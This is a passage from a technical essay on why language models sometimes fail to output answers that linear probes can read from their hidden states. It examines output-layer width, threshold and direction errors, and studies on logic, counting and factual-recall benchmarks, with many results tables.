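In addition to W, their Copy-Paste Language Models have a copying layer, a pointer that spreads its probability over earlier positions in the text. A token's copying probability is the sum of the probabilities at the positions where it occurs. The probability the model gives to an extra "copy" token determines how much it relies on copying. The error signal through the copying layer has one entry per earlier position, usually far fewer than V, so less of it is lost. In a model with 135 million parameters, the standard output layer lost over 99% of the signal's norm, while the copying layer kept up to 85% at early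 positions.

These models solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size. This doesn't show what caused the failure, because a copying layer doesn't need to learn anything about individual symbols, so it would help just as much if the cause were too few training examples.

Two other experiments test the training claim more directly. In the first, Godey and Artzi let the copying layer make predictions but stopped its error signal from reaching the earlier layers. About a quarter of the improvement remained, 0.008 nats per token instead of 0.031. In the second, they trained on single bytes, with a vocabulary of 257 and a hidden size of 576, so the output layer compressed nothing. The copying layer then gave no improvement.

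The training claim predicts both results, but other explanations are possible. Stopping the signal also prevents the earlier layers from learning hidden states that suit copying, and copying one byte may be less useful than copying a whole word. The copying layer takes over work that attention would otherwise do, which may explain why predictions improve even for tokens the model doesn't copy.

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the single large output layer with several smaller ones. Each token gets a code of three or four numbers, such as 12, 40 and 56, which the model predicts one after another. A token's probability is the product of its numbers' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary add up to one. This design raises the limit on the rank of the log-probabilities, and Xue and colleagues credit this for most of the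 improvement on language modelling and reasoning tasks. The design also changes the input vectors and the number of parameters, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of rank.

Neither project tested factual recall with open-ended questions. The closest available evidence comes from multiple-choice benchmarks, where a model scores a few given answers:

| Model | SciQ | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | LAMBADA |
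|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-Paste, 1.7B, full attention | 88.2 → 89.2 | 68.4 → 68.1 | not reported | 44.5 → 46.9 |
| Copy-Paste, 1.7B, hybrid attention | 87.8 → 87.4 | 69.3 → 66.5 | not reported | 43.7 → 46.9 |
| MultiHashFormer, 1B | 69.9 → 70.2 | 59.9 → 64.4 | 31.6 → 29.8 | 30.4 → 35.3 |
| MultiHashFormer, 3B | 64.8 → 70.6 | 60.2 → 66.9 | 31.8 → 34.6 | 28.6 → 37.3 |

Each cell gives the standard model's accuracy, then the new model's. The gains are most consistent on LAMBADA, where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage. The copying layer made no clear difference on the science questions.

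MultiHashFormer scored higher than the standard model on ARC-Easy at both sizes. Its large gains at 3 billion parameters are less impressive because the larger baseline seems to have trained poorly. The standard model scored lower at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion on both LAMBADA and SciQ. Xue and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. They suggest that MultiHashFormer's lower OpenBookQA score at 1 billion parameters comes from worse representations of rare factual tokens, but a model using the same kind of code outscored the standard model at 3 billion.

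### Would a weaker training signal open a gap?

Even if gradient compression slows learning in large models, it causes a probe–generation gap only if it harms the output more than the hidden states. That seems unlikely, because the earlier layers receive the compressed gradient, while W learns from the full set of errors.

Small Pythia models give some evidence that the hidden states and the output layer can deteriorate together. Godey and colleagues found that models of up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training. Between its best checkpoint and its last, the 160-million-parameter model fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on SciQ and from 46.5% to 43.2% on ARC-Easy. Around the same time, a single direction came to dominate the output layers of the smallest models, and their last hidden states began to point in similar directions. This is a correlation in one family of models, and hidden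 states that point in similar directions can still differ in ways that a probe can use.

A gap could still arise for rare answers. A rare token's row of W gets few training updates towards the hidden states that should produce that token, whereas a probe that judges candidate answers can learn one general direction from thousands of labelled examples. The hidden state might then encode the right answer clearly while the token's row is poorly aligned with it. This readout failure would come from training, and a better-trained W of the same width would fix it. It probably doesn't explain the Volvo example, since "Volvo" is a common name and Gemma did sometimes produce it.

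Probing the models Murugan trained with the low-rank signal would test this directly. Their output layers keep the full width and the usual updates, so any extra probe–generation gap would have to come from the low-rank signal. If the signal harms hidden states and outputs alike, probe and generation scores should drop together as its rank falls.

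## Probes on the last layer compared with the model's own logits

A linear probe on the last hidden state always gives the same number as some fixed weighted sum of the model's logits, so the logits contain all the information the probe uses. If such a probe beats the model's answer, the output layer has preserved the relevant information, however narrow the layer is. The model can still answer worse than the probe because the difference between two answer tokens' logits may be the wrong weighted sum, or a good one with the wrong threshold. In the most detailed comparison so far, on yes/no logic questions, the threshold caused most of the gap in the smallest model. In the largest model, the probe ranked answers only slightly better than the logits did.

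### Every probe on h is a weighted sum of logits

Suppose W has rank d, the most its shape allows. Its rows then span the whole d-dimensional space, so some weighted sum of them equals any given vector, including the weights v of a linear probe:

$$v = \sum_t a_t w_t = W^\top a$$

The numbers a_t, one per token, depend on the probe and on W but not on the question. Taking the dot product of both sides with the hidden state gives

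$$v \cdot h = \sum_t a_t\,(w_t \cdot h) = a \cdot \ell$$

where ℓ is the list of logits. Many choices of a work, because there are far more tokens than dimensions. One of them is $a = W(W^\top W)^{-1}v$. Similar algebra recovers the hidden state itself:

$$h = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top \ell$$

So a nonlinear probe on h has no information that the logits lack either.

The logits can preserve everything in h only if W has rank d, which requires a vocabulary at least as large as the hidden size. Having many more tokens than dimensions causes the softmax bottleneck, but it also makes this rank possible. When the vocabulary is smaller than the hidden size, the logits lose some of the information in h. In Godey and Artzi's byte-level models, which have 257 tokens and a hidden size of 576, at least 319 dimensions of h have no effect on any logit, so a probe could read something there that never reaches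 the output.

Probabilities are almost as good as logits, because the constant that the softmax subtracts on the log scale cancels in any weighted sum whose weights add up to zero. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved that the log-ratios of d + 1 token probabilities are a linear function of h. These log-ratios determine h completely unless the chosen tokens' rows are too close to linearly dependent. To guard against this, they used d + 100 random tokens. They fed these compressed outputs to a system that reconstructs hidden prompts, which exactly recovered 27.0% of the prompts given to Llama 2, compared with 26.6% for an earlier system that used the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

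The four tokens on a square show how a probe can succeed where the answer fails. Let token 1 be YES and token 3 be NO, and let tokens 2 and 4 be two unrelated words, "red" and "blue". The model has to judge one true and one false statement:

| Statement | Hidden state | YES | "red" | NO | "blue" | YES − NO | ("red" − "blue") / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 6 | 1 |
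| False | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 6 | −1 |

A probe with weights (0, 1) separates the two statements perfectly, but the model answers YES to both because the YES–NO margin is 6 each time. Half the difference between the "red" and "blue" logits equals the probe's score. This is a direction error because the information is in the logits, but not in the two that decide the answer.

If the hidden states were (4, 1) and (2, −1) instead, the margins would be 8 and 4. The true statement would then have the larger margin, but the model would still answer YES to both. Subtracting 6 from each margin would fix this threshold error.

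The rank limit causes neither error. A hidden state of (−3, −1) would make the model answer NO with the same W, and the same holds for any real model whose YES and NO rows differ. The rank limit therefore can't explain why an answer that a probe finds in h is missing from the output. A gap is still possible because a probe can use any of d independent directions, while the model's choice between two tokens uses only one.

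### When a probe can read more than the logits

The equivalence applies only to a probe on the same hidden state that W receives, and many published probes read a different one.

A probe at an earlier layer can use information that the later layers discard. For example, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested five models on counting repeated words in a list. The count was linearly decodable in all five, but it reached the output only in the two that solved the task. In the other three, the decodable count and the output diverged at a particular layer inside the network, which points to a cause before the output matrix W.

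Even at the last layer, it matters whether the probe reads the state before or after the final normalization. If r is the root mean square of the state x before RMS normalization, and g is the list of learned weights, a probe on x computes

$$v \cdot x = r\,\big((v/g) \cdot h\big)$$

where v/g divides each probe weight by the matching normalization weight. The logits determine everything on the right except r. If the probe has no constant term, its yes/no verdict is the same either way. If it has one, or if it ranks answers to different questions, it can also use r, which the normalization removes.

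It is easy to normalize the last hidden state twice by mistake. According to *On the Tip of the Tongue*, common software returns this state already normalized, and an earlier version of the paper normalized it again. The resulting states reproduced the model's top token in only 16–88% of checks, compared with 96–100% after the correction. The mistake had led to a false conclusion about differences between model families.

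When a probe is applied to h after a candidate answer, as in Gekhman and colleagues' work, the equivalent weighted sum uses the logits at that later position. This sum has no simple relation to the probability that the model gave the answer.

Limited numerical precision can also hide information that the logits contain in principle. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) measured how strongly each direction of GPT-2's 768-dimensional hidden state affects the logits, and found that roughly a dozen directions, those after about the 755th, have almost no effect on them. If a unit step along a direction changes the logits by a vector of length σ, recovering the hidden state's value along that direction from the logits requires a weight vector of length 1/σ. This amplifies rounding errors in the logits by the same factor, so when σ is very small, they can obscure the signal.

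Models seem to use these directions to control their confidence. A component can increase the state's norm without favouring any token, and the normalization then shrinks the rest of the state, which flattens the output distribution. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found individual features in these directions that strongly affect output entropy through the normalization. A probe for correct answers could plausibly benefit from these features, since confidence is a useful clue to correctness, but the same clue is visible in how peaked the output distribution is.

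### How much a few hundred logits contain

The equivalence guarantees that about d logits, which would be thousands, are enough to match a probe on h, though far fewer may be enough in practice. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) compared linear probes on hidden states with linear probes on logits in three models that take images as well as text. They showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. They then used the probes to predict other properties of that object, whether or not the question mentioned them.

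These are the accuracies for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes:

| What the probe reads | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 12% | 33% | 50% |
| The "yes" and "no" logits | 14% | 37% | 56% |
| 10–13 logits, for all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 54% | 65% |
| 33–41 logits | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| 165–205 logits | 85% | 100% | 84% |
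| 495–615 logits | 85% | 100% | 87% |
| Hidden state, best layer | 85% | 100% | 89% |

The two answer logits contain almost no information about these properties, while a few hundred logits contain nearly as much as the best hidden state. That state could come from any layer, so this is a stricter test of the logits than the equivalence requires. The logits were less informative about the rest of the picture. Estimates of the number of other objects were off by an average of 0.84 when based on 495–615 logits, compared with 0.60 for the hidden state and 2.00 for a baseline without any information.

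Many commercial services reveal only the 20 highest logits for each reply. When Fedzechkina and colleagues imitated this by setting all other logits to the lowest of the 20, accuracy with the largest set of logits fell sharply, to 48% for colour, 64% for shape and 67% for size. A gap between a probe and the log-probabilities from such a service could therefore come from the missing values.

These experiments measure what the logits retain, and the reply didn't have to express most of the probed properties. Cases where the model should have expressed the information but didn't are more relevant to the output-layer explanation.

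### A logic task with exact labels

Villuri and colleagues studied that case with questions whose right answers are certain. They applied 30 patterns of logical deduction, each 8 to 16 steps long, to 20 topics. The model saw the premises and a candidate conclusion and had to reply YES or NO. Each of the 600 true conclusions had a foil, a false conclusion that differed in one respect. Most foils reversed a statement, but some only rearranged its words. For example, if the true conclusion was that an application builds successfully and a module counts as tested, the foil was that the module builds successfully and the application counts as tested.

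A language model wrote these foils and could have left a telltale pattern in them. To check this, Villuri and colleagues made another 503 foils with fixed rules, such as negating the main clause or turning "some" into "all". The probe did just as well with both kinds of foils included.

Each probe was trained on 29 of the 30 patterns and tested on the remaining one, with each pattern held out in turn. The layer was also chosen using only the training patterns. A probe therefore couldn't succeed by recognising a pattern it had seen, or because the test questions had influenced the choice of layer.

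The main measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and doesn't depend on any threshold. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen3:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reply, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice of YES or NO, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with a fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
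| YES–NO margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin, AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.057–0.096 | 0.001–0.019 | 0.000–0.019 |

The smallest model's margin ranks the conclusions well, but the model always answered YES because even its lowest margins were above zero. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

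Subtracting one constant from the margin raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. The constant, fitted without the pattern under test, was about 2.93, so the model should have answered YES only when YES was at least 19 times as likely as NO. Centring the margins on their median did equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are true.

The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the threshold accounts for 31 points of the 40-point gap between the model's replies and the probe. The remaining 9 points are harder to attribute. The best probe at this size reads layer 18, not the last layer, and it reads the state at the answer token, one position after the state that produces the answer. The answer was always YES, so the token itself doesn't help the probe. Some of the difference may therefore come from a direction error at W, and some from information that the later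 layers lost or that only this position contains. However, when Villuri and colleagues probed this model layer by layer, at both the answer token and the last token of the prompt, the AUC levelled off at 0.95–0.96 from about layer 16. If it stays at that level up to h, a direction error at W accounts for most of the remaining 9 points.

At 8B, the threshold was already about right, and most of the difference between 84.8% and 94.3% came from free replies that contained neither YES nor NO. The remaining gap of 0.008 in AUC is barely distinguishable from zero. At 4B, the gap is similarly small but still has some practical value, since the probe was right on 63% of the 82 questions that the model got wrong.

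### What moves the threshold

Villuri and colleagues also tested five models from three families on prompts that combined three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). Some of this drop is unavoidable, since shifting a good ranking away from its threshold has to lower accuracy. But the ranking itself changed little, so most of the effect of the wording came from the shift relative to the threshold.

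Worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect as the fitted constant. With four examples, the 0.6B model's average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to about 82%. The AUC hardly changed, going from 0.880 to 0.893.

The offset isn't a fixed preference for the word YES. Estimating it from prompts with placeholder content raised accuracy to only 55.9%, and a constant fitted for one phrasing worked less well for others. The offset also doesn't come from the training that turns a model into an assistant, because the 0.6B model already had a large offset before that training.

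No constant could fix the remaining 30 combinations, which used arbitrary symbols as labels, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. W is unlikely to be the cause, because its rows for A and B are the same in every prompt, and only the earlier layers can compute which letter stands for which answer.

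This affects how to interpret other reported gaps. Ding and Zhang use careful controls in their study of cause and effect. Their probe has to reverse its answer when the evidence reverses, while a probe with a random direction has to stay at chance. But their gap is a difference between two accuracies, so a bad threshold would increase it just as a bad direction would. Also reporting the AUC of the Yes–No margin would distinguish the two.

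### Where the margin does less well

A probe can also do well on the logic task without any logic, because some false conclusions are implausible in themselves. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the conclusions alone, and it still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. The conclusion-only probe reached 0.933 on negated conclusions but only 0.592 on foils that swapped the roles of two things, where the probe with premises reached 0.915.

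They therefore built a second task without such clues. An ant starts at a fixed point and makes a series of moves on a grid, and each candidate answer gives a final position. Every false position is the true end point of another path with the same number of moves, so the candidate alone doesn't show whether it is correct. A probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500.

The 0.6B model again answered YES to every question. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a gap of 0.118. On paths of four to six moves, the AUCs were 0.538 and 0.581, both close to the chance level of 0.5.

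The short-path results are the study's strongest evidence that a probe can detect something the margin doesn't reflect. The margin's advantage over guessing was 83% of the probe's on the logic task, but only 43% on the short paths. The gap was larger on the cleaner task, so I doubt that a threshold would explain most of the gap on other tasks where the model can partly work out the answer. But the best signal was again at layer 18, so some of this gap may arise before W.

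Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusion themselves, which is closer to how most people use them. Ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. With careful labels at 4B parameters, the visible features reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The wrong answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could spot from the text alone. Visible features probably predict correctness less well for short factual answers, since "BMW" looks as complete as "Volvo". But a study that probes generated answers should still include a baseline built on visible features.

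It is unclear whether these results would hold for natural questions. Both verification tasks are synthetic and in English, with only two answer tokens, and no model was larger than 8B. A threshold error is easiest to define with two tokens. An open factual question can have thousands of names as candidate answers. Each name could have its own offset, in which case no single constant would correct them all.

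### Direction errors in the output layer

The clearest direction errors at W come from models early in training. He et al. compared a probe with the model's own two-token margin on the task of choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, about 0.4% of the way through, the probe was close to perfect while the model's own choice was at chance. Both were applied to the same normalized state, so the equivalence holds exactly, and a suitable weighted sum of the model's logits would also have been close to perfect.

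The width of W can't explain this gap, because the width stays the same throughout training and the gap later closed on several tasks. He and colleagues also trained models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the output layer, W. The slower that layer learned, the larger the early gap between the probe and the output. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. The final losses were almost equal.

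Changing either the rows of W or the hidden states could correct a direction error, so the error alone doesn't show which is wrong. On Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000, swapping in the output layer from the finished model raised accuracy on verb agreement from 80.0% to 92.5%. But when He and colleagues first rotated the finished layer to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. So the gain depends on the finished layer's orientation, not only on how its rows lie relative to each other.

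Counting may be an example of a direction error in fully trained models. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) attributes the error to how W is trained. Each time a digit comes next in the training text, its row of W moves towards the hidden state at that point. Most digits occur in contexts such as dates and numbered lists, so their rows end up pointing towards those contexts rather than towards the direction that encodes a count. The cosine between the count probe and the output layer was 0.035, compared with about 0.012 for random directions and 0.115 for a feature that the model does output. Retraining only nine rows of W for 300 steps raised the average probability of the correct digit from 0.009 to 0.440.

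The retraining didn't change the width of W, so the improvement is evidence for a readout error rather than a lack of expressivity. The correct digit still got less than half of the probability after retraining, so the result doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the original rows caused the whole gap.

The small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. How well a direction u separates two classes depends on

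$$d' = \frac{u \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)}{\sigma_u}$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states of the classes and σ_u is the spread within a class along u. A direction at a large angle to the difference in averages can still separate the classes well if the spread along it is small. In Villuri and colleagues' 4B model, the cosine between the YES–NO direction and the difference in averages was only 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Yet d′ was 3.74 for this direction and also for the best probe. At 0.6B the values were 1.72 and 2.28, so the direction did cost something there.

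*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) also studied counting, using last-layer probes in seven models. The probes recovered the true count in 92–98% of cases, while the models' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 89%. A probe that is right 95% of the time will be right in most of the cases where the model is wrong, even if its errors are unrelated to the model's. The paper therefore examined the models' wrong answers separately, and the probes still recovered the true count in 85–96% of them. Always guessing the most common count would have been right in 11–26% of these cases.

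On the same wrong answers, a similar probe for the number the model gave was right in only 40–76% of cases. The model computes that number from h through W, so a low probe score means only that this kind of probe didn't find the information, not that the hidden state lacks it.

### Separate directions for knowledge and prediction

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, argue that direction matters more than the logic task suggests. They trained two probes on the hidden state just before the model names an option. One predicts the right option, and the other predicts the option that the model will choose. They tested them on a wide range of benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the first probe was than the model:

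| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age | Social bias | +9.3 | +29.3 |
| BBQ, religion | Social bias | +0.7 | +10.6 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | Academic knowledge | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU, social sciences | Academic knowledge | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, STEM | Academic knowledge | +0.2 | +0.2 |
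| ARC-Challenge | School science | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA | Medical research | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The model uses the same W on all of these benchmarks, and on each one it only has to choose among three or four option symbols. If the width of W caused the gap, it would be hard to explain why the gap is about 20 points on one benchmark and close to zero on another.

The large gaps may partly come from what the probe learns about the benchmark. In about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information. Llama selected this option in only 13–27% of cases, while the probe selected it in 38–51%. A probe trained on labelled BBQ questions can learn that this option is often right, and so correct for how rarely Llama selects it, even if Llama doesn't encode the answer to each question. A probe could make a similar correction on TruthfulQA, which consists of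 questions where the popular answer is wrong.

A simple threshold error is a less likely explanation here than in the logic task. Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that spread the model's choices most evenly over the options. They also presented each question with its options in several orders. Adding a constant to the logit of one option symbol would therefore help little.

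In the middle layers, the average angle between the two probes' sets of directions was 60–80 degrees. In the late layers it was close to 90, about the same as for random directions. However, the projections of the hidden states onto the two sets were still fairly similar, with a similarity of 0.4–0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most about 0.2 for random directions.

Two directions can be nearly at right angles and still give similar projections, because hidden states don't vary equally in all directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but if all hidden states have the form (t, t), both give the score t. The near-right angle therefore exaggerates how separate the two signals are, and the similarity of the projections is the better guide. Still, across eight benchmarks, the probe and the model disagreed more often where the angle was larger. The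 rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the Qwen correlation could be due to chance.

Park and colleagues also changed the hidden states at several middle or late layers while the model was answering. They moved each state along the prediction directions until its scores on those directions followed those of the probe for the right answer. On TruthfulQA, this raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. Qwen's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 64.1%, far below its probe's 80.1%.

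This is good evidence against the expressivity claim for these questions, because changing the hidden states produced the right options without any change to W. It is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the adjustment relies on probes trained with the right answers to similar questions. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA in its own words, the same adjustment raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

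Most of these probes read earlier layers, so part of the gap could arise before W. But on TruthfulQA, a probe for the right answer in Llama grew more accurate through the network and levelled off in the higher layers, where it was still more accurate than the model itself. If the information also survives the final normalization, some weighted sum of the logits would recover it, and the error would lie in the direction used to read out the answer.

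## Measurements on factual questions

Measurements on open factual questions, where thousands of names are possible answers, also suggest that the width of the output layer is not the main cause of the gap. Models recognise many answers that they rarely produce, and most of that difference probably arises before the output matrix W. The gap doesn't consistently grow as the hidden size shrinks relative to the vocabulary, and models often produce a previously missing answer when the prompt changes but W stays the same.

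### A test with hard-to-guess answers

Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, which is built on facts from the database Wikidata. They used four relations: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. A model can't guess a spouse the way it can sometimes guess a capital city, since there are only about 200 capitals. Each question also has a single, unambiguous answer. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 test questions for each model.

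For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, then judged whether each answer meant the same as the one in the database. On every relation, at least 90% of the answers it accepted were right, and none of the 540 rejected answers checked by hand should have been accepted. For 64% of the questions, the database's answer did not appear among the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

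Each candidate answer received three output scores (its probability, its length-adjusted probability and P(True)) and a probe score. The probe had a higher average K than any of the output scores in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its K exceeded the best output score's K by an average of 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, which gives the overall figure of 40%. A smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, found a relative gap of 12.5%.

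The same increase in K gives a larger relative gap when the baseline is lower. On the Volvo question, a rise in K from 5/8 to 8/8 is a relative gap of 60%. Since K can't exceed 1, a relative gap of 57% on any one relation requires the best output score to rank less than 64% of the pairs correctly, and guessing would give 50%. Gemma's large gap is therefore partly due to how poorly its output scores ranked the pairs.

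K depends only on the order of the candidates for one question. P(True) increases with the difference between the logits of the two verdict letters, so adding the same constant to that difference for every candidate would leave K unchanged. The threshold error that caused most of the smallest model's gap on logic questions therefore can't contribute to the gap here. Villuri and colleagues conclude from their logic questions that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. That may be true here too, but correcting a single threshold would not reveal it. Offsets that differ between names could still affect K. If a model favours "BMW" in every question about manufacturers because the name is common, correcting for that would change the order.

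### Right answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. When Gekhman and colleagues used a stricter count, requiring that no sampled answer was right and that the model gave the database's answer a probability below 1%, these cases still made up 7.2% of the questions.

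Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many candidates. For the questions about spouses, the judge's totals imply an average of more than 200 different answers per question, so a random ranking would typically have less than a 1% chance of putting a given answer first. Luck is harder to rule out for questions with few candidates, such as the Volvo question, which had six.

Ranking pairs well is not the same as finding the answer, however. The researchers also used the scores to pick one answer per question, with these accuracies:

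| How the answer is chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Sample with the highest probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| The same, with the right answer added if missing | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |

Gemma has the largest gap in K, but choosing its answers with the probe instead of greedy decoding raises accuracy by only one point. K gives equal weight to every pair, so a probe can order most pairs correctly and still put a wrong answer first. Averaged over the three models, the samples included a right answer for 44% of the questions, and the probe picked one for 24%. So the hidden states contain useful information about which answer is right, but often not enough to identify it.

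### Knowledge, plausibility or uncertainty

A probe could score well by detecting how uncertain the model is about the question, or how plausible an answer looks, rather than whether the answer is true.

Uncertainty about the question can't explain the gap in K, because K compares answers to the same question, and a signal that is equal for all of them can't change their order. Gekhman and colleagues also guarded against this confound by training the probe on questions that the model had answered correctly.

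It is harder to rule out that the probe detects plausibility rather than truth. Earlier studies often trained probes on true answers and made-up false answers. The model would usually assign the made-up answers a low probability, so a probe could reject them on that basis alone. Gekhman and colleagues therefore took their wrong answers from the model's own samples. They also compared the probe with the answer's probability, and a probe that only reproduced this probability would show no gap. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranks first an answer to which the model assigns a probability below 1%, and these cases are the best counterexamples to the plausibility explanation.

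The objection applies less strongly to the training data. Every right answer in it was the model's greedy answer and matched the database's wording exactly. The wrong answers were sampled at a temperature of 2, which turns odds of 100 to 1 between two tokens into 10 to 1 and so makes unusual answers more common. The probe could therefore have learned to prefer likely answers or tidy wording. Preferring likely answers would make it worse at finding those the model almost never produces, but preferring tidy wording could help it, because the added answers come straight from the database. In a text-only control, the facts in the training questions did not help to classify the test answers, which makes a text-based shortcut less likely.

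The visible text features that matched the probes of Villuri and colleagues support a more sceptical view of probes in general, as does other work. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites research in which a predictor trained on several models' past answers judged correctness about as well as probes made for one model. If that holds widely, much of what a probe detects is information about the question and answer that any capable model could supply. The paper also cites evidence that a model's hidden states look the same when it retrieves a wrong fact as when it retrieves a right one. A probe should then fail on those errors, which would fit the many questions on which the probe here picked a wrong answer although a right one was available.

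Error detectors trained on hidden states from one dataset tend to fail on others. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same four relations, so the probes may rely on cues specific to spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. If so, the gap on these questions would still hold, but the hidden states would be less likely to contain a general signal of truth.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

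Even if the probe does detect knowledge, it uses the state after the candidate answer, whereas the model applies W to the state at the end of the question to choose the answer's first token. A language model computes the state at each position from that position and earlier ones only, so the state at the end of the question is the same whichever candidate follows. The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" may therefore depend on information that the model retrieved only after processing those words.

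According to *Masked by Consensus*, earlier work found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in specific tokens. If those tokens belong to the answer, W has already helped to choose them by the time the signal appears. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes that the signal has two sources, the flow of information from the question to the answer and the generated answer itself. Its experiments, on 12 models and four question-answering datasets, blocked the flow of information from key question tokens and tracked how the probe's predictions changed. To the extent that a probe's verdict comes from the generated answer, there is no signal at the end of the question for W to express.

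The results by layer fit this account. Gekhman and colleagues found that probe performance levelled off from about layer 11 or 12 of 32 and dropped only very slightly at the end. So the information the probe uses after the answer remains almost to the output layer, and the logits at that position must contain nearly all of it. The logits don't express it as a judgement of correctness because the prompt doesn't include a question about whether the answer was right.

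P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. It had a higher K than either form of answer probability in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Llama's small gap is largely due to P(True), since the gap between its probe and either form of answer probability is considerably larger.

The model computes both P(True) and the answer's probability with the same output matrix W, so the width of W is unlikely to explain the difference between them, especially since a layer with thousands of dimensions can easily give one name the highest probability. The more natural explanation is that checking a name is easier for the model than retrieving one.

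P(True) closes only part of the gap, and the rest is harder to explain. The output vectors for the verdict letters may lie along a direction that captures the available information poorly. The verification prompt may also cause the earlier layers to compute something different from what they compute when the answer directly follows the question.

### The gaps against the width of the output layer

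The expressivity claim predicts larger gaps in models with a lower d/V. The last column of this table gives another measure of unexpressed answers, the number of percentage points by which the accuracy of choosing with the probe rises when the researchers add a missing right answer to the samples:

| Model | d | V | d/V | Relative gap in K | Gain from adding the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
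| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 256,000 | 1.4% | 57% | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 3.2% | 14% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 151,936 | 3.4% | 12.5% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 12.5% | 48% | 11.9 |

Gemma fits the prediction, with the lowest ratio and the largest gap in K. Mistral does not fit it, because its ratio is almost four times Llama's, yet its gap is more than three times as large. The two models have the same hidden size, so their logits have the same maximum rank, but Mistral's vocabulary is only about a quarter the size of Llama's.

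On the other measure, the models rank in the reverse of the order the expressivity claim predicts. Gemma, which has the lowest ratio, gains least from the added answers, and Mistral, which has the highest, gains most. This measure depends on the quality of the probe, because a poor probe would not pick the right answer even if it were among the options. But it is closer to what the claim is about, which is answers that the model recognises but can't generate.

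The comparison is suggestive at most, because it covers only three or four models, and they differ in training data, training methods and architecture. Gemma also received a differently worded prompt, because it doesn't support the separate instruction field that the other two used. Comparing models that differ only in their output layers, such as the eight that Godey and Artzi trained with different output ranks, would be more informative. In any case, the ratio is a poor guide when a question has a single right answer, and all four hidden sizes are more than 140 times 2 ln V.

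### The Volvo question, token by token

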